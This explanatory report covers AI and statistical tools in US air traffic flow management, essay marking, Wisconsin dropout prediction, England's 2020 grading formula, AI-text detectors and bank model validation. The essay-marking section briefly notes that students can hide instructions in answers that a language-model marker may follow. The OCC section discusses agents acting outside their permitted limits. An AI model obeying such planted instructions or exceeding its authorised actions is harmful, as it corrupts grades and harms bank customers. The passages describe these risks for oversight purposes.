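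Accounts of who would use the tool have differed. AVweb's *FAA Turns to AI To Ease ATC Strain* reports that, while companies were still competing for the contract, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said a controller would get a notice suggesting a slight change of flight path up to two hours before a conflict. After the launch, ASI's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that the tool was for traffic managers, who look after the airspace as a whole, while controllers would go on separating aircraft. The two uses call for different training and testing, because a controller handling a dozen aircraft has far less time to question a suggestion than a specialist at a planning desk.

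### The dispute over testing and training

On the day SMART started, Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, called for the FAA to suspend it. He accused the agency of using his constituents as "guinea pigs" for an unproven system. In a longer statement in *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'* (Common Dreams), he said he had learned that nobody had consulted controllers on the design or trained them before the launch. He wanted controller feedback and independently verified stress testing first.

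The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, confirmed part of this. WVIA's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the union said it had not been involved in the "design, testing, or implementation" of SMART and so could not speak to the effect on its members' work. This is narrower than Beyer's statement, since the union did not call the system unsafe or say whether individual controllers had any training.

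Dave Riley, who retired in 2020 after more than 20 years as an FAA controller, had a different objection. He thought the FAA was overselling SMART and that the tool would do little about the shortage of controllers. The FAA had about 11,000 certified controllers in April 2026, more than 1,500 below its target, according to Common Dreams, citing the Washington Post. Riley still called SMART a step in the right direction, and he was not worried about software endangering aircraft, because controllers would still separate them.

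The FAA and ASI replied mainly that people make every decision. "The machine never makes a decision," Buckendorf told KUNR, and he attributed much of the scepticism to people not knowing the product. Duffy called Beyer's criticism "complete stupidity" and argued that better weather forecasts lead to better decisions. Neither reply addresses Beyer's request for test results, and a person who makes the final decision can still have no way to tell that a forecast is wrong.

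Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that speaking to Bedford eased some of Beyer's worries. A week later, Beyer joined more than two dozen lawmakers in asking for a pause. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), they ask which models SMART uses and how the FAA validated them, including for severe weather, degraded data and outages. They also ask whether the FAA completed its own safety risk evaluation, and whether staff record the recommendations they reject. The lawmakers point out that a White House memorandum lists AI in "traffic control systems" as high-impact, a category that requires testing before use, an impact assessment with independent review, and operator training. They ask whether the department has put SMART in that category.

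On 13 October, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine both platforms. They worried, among other things, that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information", according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*. The word "hallucinate" suits language models better than a forecasting tool like SMART, which is more likely to produce a traffic count or storm track that looks plausible but is wrong.

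### Results so far

On 10 November the FAA extended SMART to all 22 centers that control high-altitude traffic across the country. The agency said that since the launch the system had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel.

That is between three and four flights a day over 50 days, and about 30 hours of flying time in total. The saving is also an estimate, because it compares the route an aircraft flew with one it did not fly. If a storm dissipated earlier than forecast, the original route might have been just as quick. The figures cover only time and fuel, not whether any sector became busier than forecast or how often local managers rejected a recommendation.

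The lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any nationwide use. Ninety days from the launch was 20 December, so the expansion came 40 days early. Davis reports that officials told NewsNation SMART underwent phased testing, employee training and assessments before it expanded beyond the Washington area. House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had still received no "substantive information" showing proper validation. Both statements could be true, since the FAA may have tested the system without releasing the results. According to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*, the agency declined to comment and said it would answer the lawmakers directly.

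A nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the expansion, led to some 5,000 cancellations that day and made the argument more heated. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reports that ASI denied any connection with its products, and officials attributed the stop to a telecommunications failure. The timing is therefore no evidence against SMART, but the failure showed how much the air traffic system depends on its data links.

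### Does a flow tool affect safety?

According to FedScoop's account of the launch, SMART is meant to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. That doesn't mean a fault in it could cause only delays, because the effects also depend on how a reroute reaches the controller.

The number of aircraft in a sector depends on how many enter and how long they stay:

average number of aircraft = entries per minute × minutes in the sector

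If 40 flights an hour each spend 12 minutes in a sector, the controller handles an average of 8 aircraft at a time, with peaks well above that. Suppose the software forecasts a peak of 18 aircraft in a western sector and 10 in an eastern one, and each sector can safely take 15. It recommends rerouting four flights through the eastern sector, and the managers agree, which brings the forecast peak to 14 in both sectors.

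The western controller is better off than the eastern controller, who has four more crews to greet, instruct and hand over to the next sector, and more pairs of aircraft to keep apart. There are n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs among n aircraft, so going from 10 aircraft to 14 raises her total from 45 to 91. Most pairs are too far apart to matter, but work can still grow faster than traffic because the number of pairs does. The direction of the new flights also matters, because four aircraft that cut across an existing stream create new crossing points to watch, while four that join it need little more than spacing.

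A reroute based on a storm forecast made hours earlier can send 14 aircraft into a controller's sector instead of 10. If the storm then drifts east and blocks part of the sector, she may be able to handle only 11. She can slow some aircraft down, refuse others or ask a colleague to take half the sector, if one is on shift. No aircraft have come close to colliding, but the reroute has left her less time for each one. A change in departure times can have the same effect if it brings several flights to one crossing point at the same time.

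The FAA has treated traffic volume as a safety matter. During the government shutdown of November 2025, when controllers were working without pay and reports of strain were increasing, the FAA (2025) announced a plan to temporarily cut flights by 10% at 40 busy airports to maintain safety. The FAA (2023) also said that its 169 new routes along the East Coast would increase safety, and a senior official said they would "reduce complexity and redistribute volume". SMART also redistributes volume, one flight at a time, so a mistaken move could make the system less safe.

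The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* supports this reading. It calls SMART a "planning layer" and says that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart, but that "SMART helps them do that."

The effect could well be favourable. A good forecast would have kept the western controller from having to handle 18 aircraft, and today's traffic managers have to combine information from separate screens and spreadsheets. However, the Department of Transportation also wants SMART to use spare airspace and increase capacity. A sector that regularly runs at 14 out of 15 has less room for a forecasting error than one that runs at 10. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how accurate the forecasts are and how much of the spare room the FAA fills with extra flights.

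ASI is right that SMART does not separate aircraft, and the layers below it would probably catch the consequences of most bad recommendations. This justifies a lower standard of proof than for collision avoidance, but SMART still needs a safety assessment. The most useful evidence would compare forecast and actual peak traffic in each sector, especially in sectors that received rerouted flights. Radar already records the data needed for this comparison.

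### Learned tools in Europe and Asia

European services also use learned models mainly for planning. The Maastricht centre of EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental air traffic organisation, handles high-altitude traffic over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany. It uses models trained on past flights to predict the route an aircraft will actually take, which can differ from the flight plan because controllers often offer crews a shortcut. Better predictions give more accurate traffic counts, which supervisors use to decide when to split a sector between two teams.

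Predicting arrival times suits machine learning because radar supplies the true landing time of every flight within hours, so an air traffic service can check its model's predictions against all of them. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. The main difficulty is predicting arrivals on unusual days, such as those with a rare wind or a closed runway, because the model has few examples to learn from.

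After giving an instruction by radio, many controllers also have to type it into their display so that other software can use it. The German Aerospace Center has worked with several European air traffic services to develop speech recognition software that fills in the entry for the controller to check. Much of the testing has taken place in simulators. Such software can also compare the crew's reply with the instruction and flag a mismatch. An uncorrected wrong entry could be dangerous, because conflict detection tools would then use a height that the controller never assigned.

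In digital towers, cameras and screens replace the view from the window. Controllers have directed traffic at London City Airport from a building in Hampshire since 2021. Digital towers don't need machine learning, but image recognition can be added to label and follow aircraft. At Heathrow, low cloud can hide the runways from the tower. In 2019 the UK air traffic service NATS began a trial there, outside live operations, of software that used camera images to recognise when a landed aircraft had left the runway. Singapore's aviation authority has worked with NATS on a digital tower prototype for Changi airport.

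### Agents that control simulated traffic

Project Bluebird goes further than any of these tools by investigating whether AI agents could give the instructions themselves. NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter started it in 2021 with public research funding. An agent receives the positions and flight plans of the aircraft in a sector and produces the headings, heights and speeds that a controller would radio to the crews.

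The agents train on a digital twin, a simulator that reproduces part of the airspace over England from recorded traffic. Real aircraft respond differently to the same instruction because heavily loaded ones climb more slowly and some crews react later. The simulator therefore draws each response from a range of likely ones. An agent trained only on perfectly predictable aircraft could learn to leave gaps that are too small for real ones.

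The team can count losses of separation, extra miles flown and instructions given. These counts don't measure everything that makes a good controller, so experienced instructors also judge the agents, using exercises and standards from the course that trainee controllers must pass. An agent might avoid every conflict with many small turns and still fail because no colleague could follow its plan or take over from it.

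This test is more demanding than those in most academic work on the subject, which tends to simplify the airspace, but an agent that passed it would still be far from ready for operation. A human trainee who passes the course spends months controlling live traffic under supervision before working alone. The course also assumes abilities that any trainee has but an agent may lack, such as understanding a frightened pilot or realising that a radar track makes no sense.

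The usual next step is a shadow trial, in which an agent receives live traffic data and proposes instructions that nobody transmits. This would show how the agent handles real data, including missing and faulty data, but much less about the results of its decisions, because the aircraft follow the human controller. If the agent proposes a left turn and the controller orders a descent, the traffic that follows reflects the descent, and only the simulator can estimate what would have happened after the left turn.

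## How schools and exam bodies mark, predict and flag students

Schools and exam bodies use software to mark essays, predict which students will drop out and flag students who may have cheated. They can seldom check its output as quickly as an air traffic service can check a predicted landing time. A school that acts on a dropout prediction, for example, waits years to see whether the student graduates.

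### How software marks an essay

The first essay-marking programs, in the 1960s, measured features that a computer could count, such as an essay's length and number of commas. A program of this kind calculates these features for essays that people have already marked and finds the weights that best reproduce the human marks, much as a lender fits a scorecard to past loans. It then applies those weights to new essays. A long essay scores well only because people tended to give long essays high marks, so a student who knows this can gain marks by padding.

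Later programs added features to account for meaning. They compare the words in an answer with those in answers already marked, and treat words that appear in similar contexts as related, so "doctor" and "physician" count as nearly the same.

A large language model can mark without this training. A teacher or exam board gives it the question, the marking scheme, the student's answer and perhaps a few marked examples, and the model generates a mark and usually a comment. This takes far less preparation but brings new problems. The same answer may get a different mark on a second run, or after the supplier updates the model. The comment may not describe what led to the mark, because the model generates both as text. A student can also hide an instruction to the model in an answer, and the model may follow it.

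### Which answers a person marks in Texas

Texas uses the older, trained kind of automated marking on a very large scale. Its STAAR state tests have had six to seven times as many written answers since a redesign. Officials expected having people mark them all to cost $15 million to $20 million, according to the San Antonio Report. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year.

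The state's supplier, Cambium Assessment, trains separate models for each question. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how they score the reading and writing tests. An essay earns up to 3 points for ideas and up to 2 for conventions such as spelling and grammar. Two people would normally score it, and the test adds their scores together. The software imitates this with one model that predicts the first reader's score and another that predicts the second's. Each model gives a probability for every possible score, and the software combines them:

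P(total = 2) = P₁(0) × P₂(2) + P₁(1) × P₂(1) + P₁(2) × P₂(0)

Suppose that for one essay's conventions the models produce these invented probabilities:

| | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Second model | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A total of 2 then has a probability of 0.36 and a total of 3 has 0.35, so the software awards 2, the most likely total. Another model estimates how likely the software's score is to match a human one. Borderline essays like this one tend to get a low estimate, which is the most common reason for sending an answer to a person.

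In spring 2024 the state scored 9.7 million answers in these tests as follows:

| Who gives the final score | Which answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A person | The software has low confidence in its score | 16% |
| A person | A random sample, to check the software | 10% |
| A person | Unusual answers, for example with many words missing from the training essays | 2% |
| The software | All the rest | 72% |

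The low-confidence group was meant to be the bottom tenth. It grew because Cambium retrained the models during the test period, using the first answers that people had marked, and then rescored everything. The old and new models each picked a bottom tenth, and the two sets only partly overlapped. The people who mark these answers don't see the software's score, and their score is final.

The checks are weakest when the software scores an answer wrongly but with high confidence. Unless the answer also looks unusual, a person will see it only if it is in the random sample. If there were 1,000 such answers, about 100 would be in the sample and be corrected. That would still be enough to reveal the problem. Reviewing only the low-confidence answers would not reveal it, because those answers are harder than average by design.

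On the English version of Texas's STAAR test, some answers automatically get zero without anyone reading them: essays of eight words or fewer, essays that mostly copy the passage, and longer answers written mainly in Spanish. People mark every written answer on the Spanish version, according to Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). A parent who doubts a score can ask the school district to request a human rescore, for a fee that the state waives if the score changes.

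A state law passed in 2025 will replace STAAR with three shorter tests a year from the 2027–28 school year. If Texas keeps this method of scoring, Cambium or another supplier will have to train models for the new questions and show again that they work.

### England's grading formula

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had to find another way to award A-levels, which decide most university places, and GCSEs, which students take at 16. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains the method. Teachers first gave each student the grade they thought she would most likely have achieved. They also ranked the students within each grade, because research suggested that teachers rank students more accurately than they predict results.

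The teachers' grades were generous. If Ofqual had accepted them, the share of A-level entries with the top grade, A*, would have risen from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Teachers told the regulator that they had generally predicted how a student would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so a student's grade would have depended partly on her school's approach. Ofqual decided to standardise the grades.

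For each school and subject, the exam boards predicted what share of this year's students would reach each grade or a higher one:

predicted share = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's past students who reached the grade. The boards used students' earlier exam results to predict q for this year's students and p for past students. If this year's students had done better in those earlier exams than past students, q would be larger than p and the school's prediction would rise. The last term, r, is the proportion of students whose earlier results the boards had, so the prediction for a school with little of this data stayed close to its past record.

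Suppose 20% of a school's past students got an A or better in chemistry. Earlier results predict 25% for this year's students and 22% for the past ones, and the boards have data for 80% of students:

20% + 0.8 × (25% − 22%) = 22.4%

In a year group of 50, that is about 11 students. The boards gave an A or better to the 11 students the teachers had ranked highest. If the teachers had awarded 15 students an A or better, those ranked 12th to 15th would get a B without anyone looking at their work again. In a group this large, the calculation used the teachers' ranking but not their grades. A final adjustment across all schools kept national results near the intended level.

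The formula relied heavily on a school's past results. If nobody at the school had achieved an A* in the years counted, and the new students' earlier results were no better than their predecessors', the predicted share of A* grades was zero. An exceptional student there could come first in her class and still have almost no chance of an A*. Past failures affected predictions in the same way. Ofqual illustrated the first step with a school where 4 of 89 past students had failed. For a new class of 30 with similar earlier results, the formula predicts one or two failures, even if the teachers thought that everyone would pass.

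### Who gained, who lost and why the grades were withdrawn

Past results are a poor guide for very small classes, so the boards gave more weight to teachers' grades where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, based on current and past entries. In groups of about five or fewer, they used those grades unchanged. This was statistically sensible, but it let small classes keep generous grades that larger classes lost. Private schools often have small A-level classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2.0 points at state comprehensives.

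Ofqual, the regulator, had tested the formula on the 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the formula put more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result, leaving out schools with fewer than 10 entries. However, the test assumed that schools would rank their students correctly, and there were no teachers' rankings from 2019 to test. Ofqual also reported that 96.4% of the calculated A-level grades were within one grade of the teacher's, but a difference of one grade can lose a student her university place. The calculation lowered about 39% of teachers' A-level grades.

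Whether poorer students lost more depends on which results are compared. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) compares the calculated grades with the teachers' grades and finds similar adjustments across social groups. Students from better-off areas had larger reductions at A and A*, while poorer students had larger reductions at lower grades. The advantage of private schools comes from a different comparison, between 2020 and 2019 results, so the two findings are compatible. A private school could keep more of its teachers' generous grading than a large college could, even though better-off students as a whole lost some of their predicted top grades.

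Students received their A-level grades on 13 August. After protests, the government and Ofqual gave up the calculated grades four days later. Students kept the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). No student's grade fell as a result, but students with strict teachers were again competing for places with students who had generous teachers, which was the problem the formula was meant to solve.

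Ofqual published the formula and its tests in a long report on results day, and the central calculation needs only addition and multiplication, so secrecy does not explain the failure. The report came too late for outsiders to change anything before the grades went out, but earlier publication would not have removed the main objection. A student who understood the method could see that she had a B because too few people at her school had done better in previous years, and this gave her a stronger reason to object to it.

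### Wisconsin's dropout predictions

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System ran from 2012 to 2023. Twice a year, schools received a list of students marked green for low risk, yellow for moderate or red for high. School counsellors mostly used it to decide which new high school students needed help first. The models combined more than 40 features, including test scores, attendance, discipline, family income and race. They learned from five earlier year groups whose outcomes the state already knew.

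Each model estimated a student's probability of graduating on time. The state chose a threshold of 78.5% and added a margin of about 3 points on either side. Students below roughly 75.5% were labelled high risk, those above 81.5% low risk, and those in between moderate risk. About 11% of students got the high-risk label.

The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes former students who objected to children being labeled high risk. One of them, Kennise Perry, said of those children, "you're not even giving them a chance." The Markup's follow-up article, *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), says that the predictions were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, and significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for white students. In 2021, an internal state analysis had put the false alarm rate 42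 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students. The two students who wrote the follow-up did not know the system existed until a reporter contacted them.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) reported more favourable evidence of the system's accuracy in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, which followed about 215,000 students who had received scores in 8th grade. Nearly 97% of students rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those rated moderate-risk and under 70% of those rated high-risk. The system's AUC, the ranking measure that Kozodoi and colleagues used for credit models, was 0.80.

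These results are consistent with The Markup's main figure. About 30% of high-risk students do not graduate on time, roughly ten times the rate in the low-risk group, but almost 70% do, so their warnings look like false alarms. The system separated higher-risk from lower-risk students well but predicted individual outcomes poorly. Some apparent false alarms may also have been successes, because a warning still counts as wrong if the student graduates after getting extra help because of it.

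The findings on race are harder to reconcile. Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores were closer to real graduation rates for non-white students than for white students. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, white students had scores of around 35% and non-white students around 60%. Both groups would be labelled high risk, but a school that started with the lowest scores would help the white students first. The researchers therefore worried that non-white students would get too little help, while The Markup worried that they got too many warnings.

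Both can be true, because false alarms can be counted in two ways, as with the card fraud alerts. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 students:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students flagged | 400 | 50 |
| Flagged students who graduate | 240 | 40 |
| All students who graduate | 800 | 950 |
| Share of flags that are false alarms | 60% | 80% |
| Share of graduates who had been flagged | 30% | 4% |

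Flags are more reliable in group A, but graduates in that group are about seven times as likely as those in the other group to have been flagged. A counsellor deciding how seriously to take a flag needs to know what percentage of flagged students drop out. The percentage of graduates who were flagged matters more to a student who is doing well but has been marked as a likely dropout.

### Whether the warnings helped

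An accurate warning is useful only if someone acts on it. Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels raised graduation rates by comparing students just on either side of the threshold between moderate and high risk. These students are nearly identical except for their labels, so a jump in graduation rates at the threshold would probably come from the label. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

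Among 1,888 students near the threshold between moderate and high risk, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). At the threshold between low and moderate risk, the estimated effect was 2.2 points, and the interval again included zero.

The study does not show that the system failed. A gain of 5 points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But even with almost ten years of scores for the whole state, no effect was still a realistic possibility. The method also provides little evidence about the students with the lowest scores, because they were far from any threshold. An earlier randomised trial of a similar warning system, in 73 Midwestern schools, found slightly less chronic absence after a year and no effect on suspensions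 or low grades.

The result may have been weak because schools had little guidance. The state recommended looking at high-risk students first and offered some training. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no set instructions for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what help students received. Without those records, nobody could tell whether students had received tutoring that didn't work or no tutoring at all.

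Perdomo and colleagues also questioned whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Within a school, a student's race, gender and test scores added little to the prediction, because the state's schools were so divided by income and race. The researchers argued that the state could direct help just as well with a model using only school and district data. Such a model would not label individual children and would be easier to explain, although they warned against assuming the same of a place like New York City. García Mathewson (2023), in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, quotes Cody Venzke, a civil liberties lawyer who favoured such aggregate data because it also protects students' privacy.

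In October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told districts it was pausing the system and removed the scores from its website. It advised schools to use their local data instead.

### AI-text detectors and remote exams

A dropout warning is at least meant to help the student. A cheating flag starts an inquiry into whether to punish her.

AI-text detectors estimate whether a language model wrote a piece of work. Some measure how predictable each word is, since models tend to choose likely words more consistently than people do. Others are classifiers trained on large collections of human and machine writing. Either kind can mistake a person's writing for a model's when it is plain and formulaic, as some people's writing is in a second language. Editing or paraphrasing a model's text can make it harder to detect. A plagiarism checker finds the source a student copied, so a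 teacher can compare the two texts, but a detector produces only a score, which gives an honest student nothing specific to rebut.

Turnitin, a large supplier, has claimed a false positive rate below 1% for documents in which its software finds at least 20% AI writing. Even 1% would matter over a school career. If a student submitted 40 honest essays and each had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one would be:

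1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If a student's writing style causes them, fewer students will be falsely flagged, but some will be flagged several times, and a teacher may mistake the repetition for stronger evidence. An error rate that a supplier measured on one collection of essays may also not hold for younger students or newer language models.

When work is flagged or a teacher is suspicious, schools in England usually compare it with the student's earlier writing, look at her drafts and ask her to explain it. If she has not yet signed the declaration that the coursework is her own, the school can deal with the matter itself. Once she has signed, the school has to report the case to the exam board, which can give a warning, take away marks or disqualify her. LBC's *Pupils who use AI to complete coursework face ‘life-altering’ penalties, Ofqual says* reports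 that Sir Ian Bauckham, the head of Ofqual, warned students in November 2026 that they could lose a whole A-level or GCSE. He called teachers' knowledge of their students the "most powerful weapon" against such cheating, and said detection would become harder.

Exam boards in England proved 100 cases of plagiarism involving AI in summer 2025, up from 85 a year earlier. These made up 75% of all student plagiarism cases, up from 55.4%, which implies that the total fell from about 153 to 133. Students may have switched from copying to using AI, which is harder to prove. The figures don't measure how common cheating is, because they exclude undetected cases. They also exclude honest students whom a school suspected before dropping the matter. FE News' *Exam Integrity Under Growing Pressure as AI Changes Cheating Risks* reports Bauckham's view that detection rates remain low.

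In remote exams, software records the student through her webcam and microphone and tracks what she does on the computer. It flags events such as a second voice, a face that leaves the picture, or a long look away from the screen. A person may then watch the recording, and the exam body may withhold the result while it investigates. Even when the software correctly detects that a student looked away, the flag can be misleading as a sign of cheating, because she may have been thinking, have a tic, or have heard someone come in.

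An exam body can't calculate a false positive rate for cheating without knowing which flagged students really cheated, and a recording often doesn't show that. A supplier can more easily measure how often its software recognises a face or a voice, but a high recognition rate is little evidence that the software detects cheating accurately. FE News reports concerns about inconsistent flagging and intrusive monitoring. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, a worldwide professional body, has decided to withdraw its remotely supervised exams because of security concerns. Bauckham wants closer supervision of coursework too, and 83% of the more than 4,500 teachers surveyed for Ofqual agreed that it needed more supervision or other controls. A teacher who watches a student write an essay has direct evidence of who wrote it and doesn't need detection software.

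## Testing bank models and exam scoring before use

Ofqual could only partly test its grading formula because it had no teachers' rankings from 2019. Banks have a similar problem with credit models, because the loans they can test on differ from the applications they will receive later. Bank validators have a set procedure for finding out how much this difference matters. Exam boards rely more on a single comparison of a program's marks with human markers' marks.

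### How a bank validates a model

Suppose a lender wants to replace its logistic scorecard for personal loans with boosted trees. Its developers have trained the new model on loans from 2021 to 2023. Before the lender uses the model, a validator who did not help build it examines the design, the data and the results.

The design review covers what bankers call conceptual soundness. The validator asks why the developers chose the model's features and definition of default, and whether the model behaves sensibly. A model that rates people with more missed payments as lower risk needs an explanation. The Federal Reserve accepts that studying a model's theory isn't always practical and suggests interpretability measures or comparison with other models instead. A bank can therefore approve a model whose workings nobody can follow, provided its behaviour passes review.

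Testers check the data for problems that would make a model look more accurate than it is. For example, the loan file may contain a field for calls from debt collectors. Staff fill it in after a borrower falls behind, so it predicts default very well in past data but is empty for every new applicant. Loans from the past few months look safe because their borrowers have had little time to default. The file also has no repayment records for applicants the lender refused.

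Developers usually set aside some loans at random and test the model on those. This shows whether the model has memorised its training loans, but the test loans come from the same years and so from the same economy. An out-of-time test uses loans from a later period, in this case 2024. If the AUC is 0.80 on the random sample and 0.74 on the 2024 loans, the 2024 figure is the better guide to how the model will perform. It is still weak evidence of how the model would perform in a recession, unless 2024 included one.

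AUC measures only how well the model ranks borrowers, not its calibration, which is how closely its predicted probabilities match actual default rates. Suppose the model gives 10,000 borrowers an average default risk of 5%, which implies 500 defaults, but 650 borrowers default. If every borrower's true risk is 1.3 times the estimate, the ranking and the AUC stay the same. But an applicant with an estimated risk of 6.5% has a true risk of 8.45%. With the profit figures used earlier (a £300 gain or a £4,000 loss), the lender expects to make £20.50 on her loan but will lose about £63 on average. The lender can fix this by rescaling the probabilities if it notices the error.

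Benchmarking compares the new model with an alternative, usually the model it would replace. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) lists fewer mistaken refusals and fewer bad loans among the possible benefits of machine learning, but also notes its greater technical complexity. The lender can check whether the benefits hold for its own customers by scoring the same 2024 loans with both models. If the AUC rises only from 0.73 to 0.74, the lender may keep the scorecard, whose refusals are easier to explain. The validator also examines the applicants on whom the two models disagree most, because their data often contains errors.

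Validation helps only if the validator has the power to delay the launch. US regulators use the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have the standing to get it changed. The Federal Reserve generally expects validation before first use, but accepts that an urgent business need can justify using a model earlier, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. A bank should also validate models it buys, even if the supplier withholds the code, and can do much of this by running them on its own past loans.

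### The US guidance of April 2026

These principles come from guidance that the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued together on 17 April 2026. It replaced guidance from 2011 known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's version is SR 26-2, and the OCC's is Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The law firm Orrick compares the old and new texts in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026):

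| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks for which it is most relevant | $1 billion or more in assets | Over $30 billion in assets |
| Definition of a model | Includes methods based on mathematical theory | Requires complexity, and a statistical, economic or financial theory |
| Validation procedures | Detailed, including back-testing, benchmarking and checks on computer code | The same main components, described briefly |
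| Independence of validators | Detailed treatment of reporting lines, pay and authority | The rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |

The new guidance contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of models. The OCC had already said that it would no longer give smaller banks negative feedback solely for how often or how broadly they validate their models, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025).

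There was a case for loosening the rules. Orrick reports complaints that examiners had applied the 2011 guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at community banks. A small bank with one simple scorecard may learn little from a full validation every year. But the OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, and the agencies withdrew a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models without a separate replacement. Banks now have more freedom to decide what adequate testing is, and examiners have less detailed guidance for judging that testing.

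The guidance is also concerned mainly with risks to the bank. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences and recommends the closest oversight for the models that matter most to the bank's business. This leads validators to focus on detecting bad loans, which cost a lender far more than wrongful refusals do, although a wrongful refusal may be the more serious error for the applicant.

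A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies left banks to control these systems through their general risk management and said they planned to ask the industry for information. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a commentary in American Banker, complains that bankers must sort out many of the concerns themselves. The result is odd because the guidance covers conventional credit models but not AI agents with authority to move customers' money.

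### The OCC's framework for generative and agentic AI

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which gives its examiners a framework for assessing how banks use AI in their ordinary business. The framework sorts uses into four tiers by the harm a failure could do, and the law firm Crowell & Moring sets out the OCC's examples in *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026):

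| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly and at least partly on its own; hard to reverse; high impact | Payment agents, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds |
| 2, high | Acts directly or carries great weight in a decision; a person monitors it | AI-assisted underwriting, handling of money-laundering alerts |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos |
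| 4, low | No direct action and no access to customer or financial data | General questions from staff, productivity tools |

The tiers are illustrative, and a use can move between them. For example, document summaries fit tier 2 better than tier 3 if a credit committee comes to rely on them.

The framework also groups 16 topics under six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. If an agent decides whether to release payments held for suspected fraud, an examiner might ask under purpose which payments it may release and which data it may read. An action outside those limits may count as a control failure even if it turned out well. Risk covers the harm from a wrong release and whether the bank could recover the money. Control includes data protection, cybersecurity and human approval, and oversight includes who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it.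 Under resilience, the examiner would check whether the bank can stop the agent and compensate customers, including when the software is running normally but making bad decisions. Assurance is the evidence that all these controls work.

Ordinary validation falls short for such agents. As the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* explains, their output can vary between similar prompts, and they may change often or depend on another company's model. A scorecard gives the same applicant the same score every time, so one run per test case is enough. Suppose an agent wrongly releases a payment in 1 of every 1,000 runs. The chance that a test shows the fault at least once is:

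1 − 0.999ⁿ

where n is the number of independent runs. With 100 runs it is under 10%, and the testers need about 3,000 runs to reach 95%. If the supplier updates the model, they have to start again. According to Greenberg Traurig, the framework also mentions attacks by the bank's own testers and "LLM-as-a-judge" testing, in which one language model grades the output of another. This makes thousands of runs affordable, but the judge may miss the mistakes that it would make itself, so people need to check a sample of its grades.

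The framework creates no new duties, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Since 2 November 2026, OCC examiners have needed stronger grounds for a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that a bank has to remedy. They must find an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for financial risk. According to Crowell & Moring, departing from the framework does not meet this standard by itself.

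Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticized the framework on 23 November. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's view that the OCC ignored the danger of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, and left banks to judge the effect on fair lending for themselves. The group also said that the framework omits the ultimate responsibility of boards and senior managers, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

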